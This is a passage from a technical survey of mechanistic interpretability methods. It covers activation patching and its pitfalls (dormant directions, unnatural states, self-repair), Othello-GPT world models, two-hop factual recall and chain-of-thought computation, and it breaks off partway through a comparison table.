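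Passing this test isn't conclusive, because someone has to decide which new inputs belong to the task. Most people would include other names, but might disagree about misspelled names or sentences in another language. Failing is also inconclusive, because a map can fail on new names either when the model lacks a general variable for word order or when it has one that the map doesn't capture.

### More than one explanation

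Several algorithms can fit the same network even when the maps are simple. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that multiple algorithms can match one network and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it.

Two algorithms that pass the same tests don't always conflict. For the small network, we could replace the pairs algorithm with one that computes only P and then works out the answer from P, x₃ and x₄ in a single step. This algorithm passes every test for P that the pairs algorithm passes, because it makes the same predictions. The two are compatible, since the pairs algorithm only adds detail about how the network handles the second pair.

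Williams and colleagues argue against looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. An engineer who wants to control a model's output may likewise need a different description from someone who wants to predict how it will handle new inputs. More abstract descriptions may also remain accurate in more settings. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training, tasks or model sizes, although different components carried it out.

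This argument applies to descriptions at different levels of detail, but not to rivals such as the pairs and cross algorithms. Those two differ on which inputs the network compares, and only the pairs algorithm correctly describes layer 1. When two algorithms fit equally well, researchers should check whether one is a less detailed version of the other. If it isn't, they need to find a patch or a new input for which the two make different predictions. For verbs, one algorithm might use the subject's number and the other the number of the nearest noun. Both predict "is" after "The key", but only the first predicts it after "The key next to the cabinets".

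## When interventions mislead

Every experiment that changes an activation assumes that the altered network otherwise works like the original. If that is wrong, the result may not apply to the original network. A patch can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the original network never uses. Removing an important activation may also change the output very little if later layers compensate, which can make the activation seem unimportant.

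### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the false route with a network that only copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden units and adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1:

u = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × u₁ + 2 × u₂ + 1 × u₃ = x

Only u₃ carries the input to the output. The unit u₁ varies with the input, but it is disconnected because its weight to the output is 0. The unit u₂ could change the output, but it is dormant because its value is 0 for every input.

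Suppose the original input is 1 and the contrast is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching u₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, while patching only u₁ or only u₂ changes nothing. But we can also patch along the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂, which is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

(1, 0, 1) + [(4, 0, 4) · v]v = (3, 2, 1)

The two inputs differ along u₁, and the patch writes half of that difference into u₂. This changes the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although u₃ still holds the old value. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that produce the predicted output, so it could return v as easily as u₃.

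This also explains why patching h₁ alone gave a misleading result in the small network with four inputs. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1 have the same h₁ + h₂ but differ in h₁ − h₂, which layer 2 ignores. Because the direction of h₁ is an equal mix of the sum and difference directions, the patch turns this irrelevant difference into a change in the sum.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must name the person mentioned only once. Earlier research had found that some attention heads write the order of the names into the residual stream and later heads read it, while the MLP layer in between contributes little. Makelov's team searched for a direction representing name order in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference,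 each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, leaving out the unused part removes most of the patch's effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, where the unused part is the part that the three main reading heads don't use, all three patches work.

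Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes some information and one that reads it. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Some direction in this ignored space will probably track the information, and some other direction could pass it on. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

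Makelov and colleagues also show that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL are roughly equivalent to interventions along a single direction that rely on a part of the activations that doesn't affect the output. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had not located them.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) agrees that these directions will be common in MLP layers but regards them as facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. Natural differences between inputs can lie partly along directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction may have an ignored part. In the copying network, removing that part from u₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the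 check would reject the unit that carries the input.

That calculation depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires. After rescaling, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. However, the check then accepts v as well, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both u₃ and v turn into it once we remove the ignored part. So the check is useless in the copying network, but it can work when the next layer reads several directions. In the small network, removing the ignored part of h₁ leaves the direction of the sum, and patching along that direction correctly changes nothing for the pair of inputs above.

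Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The patch in the MLP layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a null result. With two possible names, lowering the probability of the right one from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the model's preference for it without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such a patch still matters, because several components usually share a task like this, and three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Their experiment on factual recall is more open to criticism, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so each direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

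Both sides accept the mathematics, and their disagreement matters less once we specify the claim. A direction like v works well for controlling the output, but it is poor evidence about how the network computes its output on ordinary inputs, which is what most claims that a network uses a representation are about.

### States that no input produces

Patching along v works by moving the network into a state that no input produces, since u₂ is never 2. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) investigated how often interventions do this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They compared altered activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two sets of natural activations.

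One study tested three common methods on Llama language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search. All three moved the activations further from the natural ones than the baseline. The study tried each method in only one setting, so it doesn't show how large the problem usually is.

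There is also a geometrical reason to expect patching to produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 around zero. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this for every possible patch of coordinates.

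An intervention can be harmless even when it creates an unnatural state. In the small network, the average of (h₁, h₂) is (½, ½) when the first pair differs and (0, 0) when it matches. Adding the difference between these averages to an activation with a matching first pair gives (½, ½), which no input produces. But h₁ + h₂ is now 1, as it is whenever the first pair differs, so layer 2 receives the same value as it would from a real input. The patch therefore supports the claim that the network uses the sum, though it would be misleading evidence about what h₁ does alone.

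The same kind of patch does harm in an example that Grant and colleagues construct. The network has to distinguish two classes, each with two natural activations:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The next layer has three units, and the network outputs "A" if any of them is active. One unit computes ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄), where g₁ to g₄ are the four numbers in an activation, and it outputs 0 for all four activations. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and this unit then outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The two units that normally detect class A stay at 0, so the patch produces the expected answer through a unit that is never active on real inputs.

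This couldn't have happened with (½, ½) in the small network. That point is the average of two natural activations, and a ReLU unit in the next layer that outputs zero for both must also output zero for their average. No average of the natural activations in Grant and colleagues' example contains a negative number.

An edit can also seem harmless on the inputs we test but cause errors on others. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a signal from the context that can lead to a third answer, "C". With natural activations, no signal below 1.25 produces "C", but after the patch, any signal above 0.75 does. An experiment with only weak signals would miss this change.

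Their remedy changes how distributed alignment search learns its directions. For each patch, they take natural activations with the variable values that the patch should produce, and average them to get a target h*. Training then penalizes the patched activation h′ for being far from this target:

loss = loss for wrong answers + ε × ½[‖h′ − h*‖² − cos(h′, h*)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With a small ε, the patched activations in a 7-billion-parameter model moved closer to the natural ones, and the interchange-intervention accuracy stayed about the same. In a simple artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions worked better on classes outside the training set. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and Grant and colleagues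 did not find a general way to tell them apart.

### Planting false routes to test the detectors

In a real model, we usually don't know which patches succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted false routes in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit responds only when its input exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, so it stays inactive on those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention can still activate it. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off to check whether a successful patch had depended on them.

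The experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet") and choosing "he" or "she". They tested whether various detectors could pick out the successes that depended on a planted route. The score is the probability that a detector ranks such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores across models, tasks and types of planted route.

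| Detector | Route pushes single neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron stays within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural ones, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than chance at telling false successes from genuine ones, because the false ones tended to be closer. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift can change the decision through a planted route, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, a small distance does not guarantee that a patch worked through the model's own mechanism.

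Liu and Chen's clamping test examines later layers instead. It reruns the patched model, keeps each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test works well when the route drives single neurons to unusual values, partly because it is designed to remove those values. When only the combination of values is unusual, the results are much less reliable, and for pronouns in the largest model no detector did reliably better than chance.

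Liu and Chen also found that distributed alignment search often finds false routes. When they trained it on models with the more visible kinds of planted route, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from those routes. For verbs, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share for pronouns in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%, and the search still succeeded in 87–89% of cases.

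These numbers show what can happen when a convenient false route exists, but they don't measure how often one does. In the unmodified models, the clamping test flagged at most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching, average differences and distributed alignment search, which is reassuring for experiments on subject number. But at the same threshold, the test caught 80–94% of the false successes that involved unusual values in single neurons and at most 2.6% of the others, so it could have missed subtler false routes in the unmodified models.

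Liu and Chen also made the search avoid the direction it first found and the strongest directions of variation in the activations. In Qwen, when they excluded one or four of those strong directions, about 30% of the remaining successes on the verb task depended on unusual activity. Without planted units, they can't confirm that these successes were false.

### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. Suppose we add a backup to the small network. Two extra units compute d = |x₁ − x₂| a second time, and a further unit computes

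c = ReLU(d − h₁ − h₂)

The later layers then use a = h₁ + h₂ + c. On every ordinary input, h₁ + h₂ equals d, so c is 0. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 0, c equals d and all sixteen answers stay correct. Someone who only removed h₁ and h₂ would conclude that they don't matter, although they normally provide the entire value of a.

Patching in both directions reveals the problem. If the first pair differs and we patch in h₁ and h₂ from an input whose first pair matches, the backup restores the old value and the answer stays the same. If the first pair matches and we patch in h₁ and h₂ from an input whose first pair differs, c can't go below 0 to cancel the difference, so the answer flips.

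Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this kind of compensation for individual attention heads. They started with a head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the logit of the correct next token (the model's score for that token before it converts scores to probabilities). They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect close to zero. Without compensation, the logit should fall by about the original direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

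self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed attention head, has been found for many later heads across several model families, on ordinary text of the kind used for training. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied too much between heads and between tokens to be described by a single percentage. Some heads had a considerable direct effect on the logit, yet removing them did not clearly lower it. On some tokens, the later layers overcompensated and the model did better without the head.

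Part of the repair comes from a step that researchers often treat as a technicality. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head agrees with the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller number S′ then makes everything else larger. When the final normalization is the only thing that reacts,

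change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and the normalization scale before the head is removed (S) is 2% larger than the scale afterward (S′). Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so normalization alone offsets 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and so have less to cancel when one of those components is removed.

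The result also depends on how a component is removed. In one head of a small Pythia model, S was larger than S′ on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on all of those tokens when it was set to zero. Setting it to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been helping.

Neuroscientists face a related problem. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches by Otchy and others. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, which made the region look more essential than it was.

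The parallel with language models is only partial. The birds took time to recover, whereas a language model compensates within a single run, without changing its weights. The immediate effect exaggerated the region's importance in the birds, but it can understate an attention head's importance in a model. In both cases, the size of the effect depends on the part that was changed and on how the rest of the system responds.

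Compensation also complicates the clamping test, because later layers may react to the clamp itself. The preference that disappears may therefore not exactly match what the unusual activity contributed.

### Checks and what they catch

The checks a study needs depend on its claim. Testing a direction on new inputs in varied contexts may be enough to show that it can control an output. To show how the model normally works, a study also needs evidence that the patch did not change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To show that a component is unimportant, a study has to rule out the possibility that other components compensated when it was disabled.

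| Check | Failure it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the direction from many examples and test it on new ones | A direction that only forces one particular answer | A false route that works on every input |
| Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and also patch the whole activation | A dormant direction that the patch has activated | Cases where the next layer reads only one direction |
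| Repeat the patch in the residual stream | An MLP direction that the model doesn't normally use | Unnatural states further downstream |
| Measure the distance from natural activations against a natural baseline | States that no input produces | Whether the unnatural state affects the answer |
| Clamp later neurons to their natural range | Answers that depend on unusual values of single neurons | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
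| Repeat the patch in other contexts | Side effects that appear only on some inputs | Contexts that nobody tried |
| Measure what the edit does to other properties | Damage to information that the edit should have left alone | Properties for which nobody trained a probe |
| Compare direct effects with the effects of removal, patch in both directions, and try several replacement values | Later layers that make up for a missing component | Compensation that occurs under every method tried |

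## Intermediate conclusions found inside models

An intermediate conclusion is something a system works out and then uses to produce its output. In the small network with four inputs, a is an intermediate conclusion, and its effect on the answer depends on b. The effect of a state that merely triggered one particular answer wouldn't depend on b in this way. So when researchers report an intermediate conclusion in a larger model, we should ask whether the state combines with other information as we would expect from its content.

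### A board that the network never saw

The debate began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colors of many discs, some of which may have changed several times.

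In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, and the network learned to predict the next one. Nothing in the data mentioned a board, players or colors. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

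Accurate predictions alone don't show that a network represents a board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to determine from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong for only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when applied to a copy of the network with random weights.

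They then edited the board. To turn a white disc black, they adjusted the activation x step by step until the probe reported the new color:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the edited board)

Here α sets the size of each step. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly undo the edit. Editing five layers in a row worked best. If the edited board had N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

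In a second set of 1,000 tests, the edited board was a position that no legal game could reach. This is a harder test of whether the network uses a board. An edit to a reachable position might simply produce an activation like one from another game, and the network could respond with what it learned from similar games. With an unreachable position, the network has to apply the way it processes discs to a new arrangement. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

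An impossible board also raises the previous section's concern that an edited activation may work through a route the network never normally uses. However, Li and colleagues trained the probe on boards, not moves, so the edit did not specify which moves to favor. A correct response also required a whole set of moves, and an accidental route seems unlikely to have added and removed the right ones in case after case.

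### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same states. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so its prediction at each turn depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right for up to 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75%.

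The small network helps explain the difference. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. So a disc is black when "Is the disc mine?" and "Is it black's turn?" have the same answer. No linear probe could tell from the small network's raw inputs whether x₁ and x₂ match, and a linear probe for disc color has the same difficulty. Freeborn observes that learned representations often don't line up with the natural variables of their subject, and a researcher who had tried only linear probes for disc color would have missed this one.

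Editing the board was much easier with the right variables. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square at every layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Linear directions also made it possible to trace where some of the information came from. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and the vector they write for a square points almost opposite to that square's "empty" direction (an average cosine similarity of −0.86). Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. Another direction records which discs have just changed color. Subtracting it for one of those discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this direction also had an effect, though less cleanly.

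### One board or many local rules

Under a rival explanation, the activations encode the board, but the network works it out from many separate rules without having learned how Othello works. Each rule would cover a small area. For example, one might describe what usually happens to the disc on B4 when someone plays A4.

The timing of the computation gives this view some support. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game onward, the predictions were often legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe read the whole board correctly, which we wouldn't expect if the network always worked out the board first. This became more common toward the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves,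 so simpler cues may be enough.

The network still seems to use the board late in the game, since edits to the board at that stage still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. A move's legality depends on only some of the 64 squares, so the network may not need to get them all right. However, Nanda and colleagues saw similar trends when they relaxed the requirement that every square be right. The network probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

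High probe accuracy is also less impressive if much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore calculates the board as if no disc ever changed color and uses it as a floor for the probe's accuracy. The linear probe for black and white, at about 74%, falls below the floor, so keeping track of who placed each disc would account for all of its accuracy. The linear probe for mine and yours reaches about 99% and recovers 92% of the gap above the floor, so the mine-and-yours representation includes most of what the color changes add. If the top of the scale is perfect accuracy, these figures imply the unflipped board alone would be right for a little over 80% of squares.

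It still isn't clear how the network works out those changes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can decode the board even from a single-layer Othello-GPT. One layer can't replay a game move by move, so the network must infer much of the board more directly, perhaps with local rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concludes that the case for an internal board is stronger than before. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one design, but local rules could produce a decodable board in all seven.

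The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow rules, but it also describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ likewise work like local rules, but layer 2 uses only their sum, which is a single variable with a single meaning.

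The editing experiments provide good evidence that later layers use a representation of the board, however the network produces it. They provide much less evidence about whether the network has learned the general rule for when discs change color. It could instead have learned a collection of local rules that work in nearly every random game but fail in an unusual one, which would fit Freeborn's view that deep networks tend to have a fragmented understanding.

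### Facts that link two steps

A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could first identify the state as Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also skip the first step if it had learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found features that were active for Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both this path and the intermediate step through Texas. They identified the features and paths with a replacement model, a more interpretable network trained to imitate parts of the original. The imitation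 is imperfect, and it doesn't explain how attention heads choose which words to draw on. The evidence that the model uses Texas is stronger than the evidence about the paths, because the researchers tested the replaced features in the original model.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a more demanding test. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 receives a list of examples such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris." followed by a new city. To continue the pattern, the model has to name the capital of the city's country, but the prompt never mentions countries.

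The experiment patched activations between prompts that required different kinds of answer. For example, the original prompt might end with Birmingham and require the capital of its country, while the contrast prompt ends with EPFL, a Swiss university, and requires the telephone code of its country. Suppose we copy the output of some attention heads from the contrast prompt into the original. If those heads carry the contrast prompt's answer, the model should become more likely to output the Swiss telephone code. If they carry the country, it should become more likely to output "Bern", which answers neither prompt.

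Patching just two heads in layer 24 had the second effect. When the pat ​ches came from prompts about universities and telephone codes and were applied to prompts about cities and capitals, the new country's capital became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time and ranked in the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. These heads also produced similar output for prompts about the same country, even when the prompts were about different kinds of facts.

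This is good evidence that the heads carry the country in a form that later layers can use for more than one purpose. But the same patch had little influence when the prompt contained two examples instead of twenty. A much smaller Gemma model had a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism.

The second step is less well understood. The model might apply the relation "capital of" to Switzerland. Or it might raise the probability of everything Swiss and of every capital, which would favor Bern without representing the relation. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, behaved similarly when the experimenters shuffled the example answers so that each place was paired with a random capital. Those heads therefore seem to respond to the kind of answer the prompt requires, which fits the second explanation at least as well. Asking for the country north of Switzerland could help distinguish these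 explanations, because several countries are closely associated with Switzerland but only one is the right answer.

### Concepts inferred from the prompt

A model learns about countries in training, but it must work out some patterns from the prompt. In the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," the second number in each pair is the first plus 4, so the next number should be 6.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* also trained small two-layer transformers on puzzles of this kind, with a different number k to add in each. The average activation for each k, at one place in the second layer, lay almost exactly on a straight line, with the values of k in order. If t₁ and t₂ are the averages for two values k₁ and k₂, we can mix them:

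t = (1 − β)t₁ + βt₂

Steering the network with this mixture made it add roughly (1 − β)k₁ + βk₂. That number was among its three most probable answers nearly 100% of the time. So adjusting the state adjusts k, which the network still combines with the next number in the prompt.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied a less artificial task in Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt paired descriptions with words and ended with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", which the model had to complete with "moon". It gave the right word 74.6% of the time after one example and 88.0% after 24. The researchers identified a subspace that changed little from the middle layers to the late ones. They then corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the activation's component in this subspace.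 With 24 examples, restoring it at a middle layer recovered about 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word after they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88% after they corrupted the words, and 98% after they corrupted the new description. Restoring random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

Keeping only this subspace preserved most of the model's performance at most layers. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most affected layers. If the logarithms are natural, the word kept less than 37% of its original probability. But performance didn't collapse, and the drop was smaller with more examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model probably has other ways to reach the answer.

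It is less clear what the subspace contributes. The clean run had already processed the whole prompt, so its activation at the last token may contain the answer itself. If so, restoring it would help no matter what the experimenters had corrupted. They could test whether the subspace carries what the model learned from the examples by taking the activation from a prompt with the same examples but a different new description.

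Another of their experiments comes closer to this. They measured the difference between the activations for two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace for a second set, and added it there. This shifted the model's preference from one word to the other by about 17 units of log-probability, nearly as much as adding a difference measured under the second set itself. The relations among the concepts therefore seem to stay much the same across prompts. This is consistent with a general space of concepts, but a general space of answer words would probably produce the same result.

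### When training produces general rules

These experiments studied models that had already been trained. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained their own networks to find out when such representations form. Each prompt had an example that followed the rule ABA or ABB, then two new words. The answer to "dog cat dog, sun pen" is "sun" (ABA), and the answer to "dog cat cat, sun pen" is "pen" (ABB).

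The third word of the example determines which rule applies. Li and Webb averaged the activation at that word separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts, then added the difference between the averages to the activations for new prompts at every layer. They used the same words for both averages, so the difference should reflect the rule rather than any particular word. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

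| What varied in the training data | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of words used in only one role (A or B) | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

With only 200 prompts, the networks failed on new prompts, so the low flip rate is unsurprising. In the second row of the table, every word appeared only as A or only as B, yet the networks got nearly all new prompts of the same kind right. They could do this by learning which words go with which role, so it was impossible to tell from their accuracy that they weren't using a general rule.

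Li and Webb could reveal this by swapping the roles in the test data, so that words which had appeared only as A now appeared only as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 and fully separated roles failed this test, while those with larger vocabularies passed. In some networks, the method also changed during training. With small vocabularies, the flip rate was low when accuracy first reached 95% and rose sharply much later in training.

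The design of the network mattered far less than the data. The flip rate stayed at or near 100% when Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling rules. It was also 100% in a network with no attention layers, although that network learned more slowly than the transformer.

A similar pattern held for binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". It can do this by giving Bob and "tall" the same internal label, which doesn't depend on what either word means. Experimenters could swap these labels in every case when words could fill either role, but in only 44% of cases when each word always had the same role. With a vocabulary of only five, the rate was 23%.

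A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network has no general rule, because the experiment only detects a rule that one average vector can reverse. The state might record that the example follows ABA, or that the answer should be the first of the two new words. The two always go together on this task, so flipping the state can't show which one it records. These networks recognized a rule with attention heads similar to those earlier research had found in large language models, but they applied it by a different method.

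### Sub-answers in written reasoning

When a model writes an intermediate conclusion in its reasoning, it might have reached that conclusion earlier and only be reporting it. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this with short arithmetic problems. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) In a typical problem, the model has to find A given that A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. Three solved examples taught it to copy the equations, write "B = 5", substitute this into the first equation and finish with "A = 6".

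Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer, each position in the text and each variable. The sums in the test problems never appeared in the problems used to train the probes. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these were the best accuracies before and after it began to write:

| Variable | While reading the problem | While writing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| B (one step) | 50.5% | 100% |
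| A (two steps) | 17.9% | 97.4% |

Each variable's value became readable to the probes shortly before the model wrote it. Eight other models gave similar results, though the probes' early accuracy for B varied from about 29% to 67%. When Kudo and colleagues added an equation for a third variable that the answer didn't depend on, the probes' accuracy on it never exceeded 44%. So the models seem to compute the values needed for the answer as they become necessary.

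The early accuracy for B is well above chance for ten digits, so some information about the sum is present before the model starts writing. To test whether the model uses it, Kudo and colleagues patched in activations from another problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the problem statement had almost no effect on the value that Qwen wrote for B. Patching the copy of that equation in the written reasoning often changed that value. Each number generally depended on its own equation or on the most recent place where the relevant information appeared. Some other model families also depended weakly on the problem statement.

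This design makes the problem statement look less important than it may be. During each patched run, Kudo and colleagues kept the rest of the text fixed and had the model generate only the number they were testing. The written reasoning already repeats "2 + 3", so the model can read the numbers from there. In Pearl's terms, the written reasoning is a mediator, and the experiment holds it fixed and measures the effect of the problem statement that doesn't pass through it. The experiment doesn't measure how much the problem statement shaped that reasoning, a question that Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave aside. The evidence that the model hadn't already found the answer comes from the probes, which could have missed a value stored in a nonlinear form.

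The experiment's measure of success also excludes the best evidence that the model does arithmetic with a value of B. Suppose the original problem is A = 2 + B with B = 4, and the other problem is A = 1 + B with B = 6. If we patch only the other problem's value of B into the original, and the model combines it with the original equation, the answer should be 8. But the experiment counts a patch as successful only if the model gives the other problem's answer, 7. The experiment can therefore show that the model's answer depends on a state, but it may miss cases in which the model does arithmetic with that state.

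On the two-step questions about capitals, Gemma seems to find the country and the capital without writing anything in between, while Qwen doesn't finish even a single addition before it starts to write. One possible reason is that a city's country is a stored fact, whereas 2 + 3 inside an unfamiliar problem has to be computed. Another is that the examples indicated that Qwen would have room to write, so it didn't need to compute the sum early. Kudo and colleagues used only synthetic arithmetic, and they note that models may not need written reasoning for simpler tasks.

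### Comparing the cases

In all of these cases, researchers could either read the intermediate conclusion from the activations or distinguish the states that carried it, and changing those states affected the output. The cases differ more in how well they show that the state plays the particular role its content suggests.

| Case | Evidence that the state is used | Evidence that it combines with other information | Main alternative that remains |
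|---|---|---|---|
| Board in Othello-GPT | Edits change the predicted moves | Strong: the moves fit the whole edited board, even an impossible one | Local rules, rather than a general one, may produce the board |
| Country in two-step questions | Patching two heads often changes the answer | Fairly strong: a country taken from a question about telephone codes leads to its capital | The model may favor any capital associated with the country |
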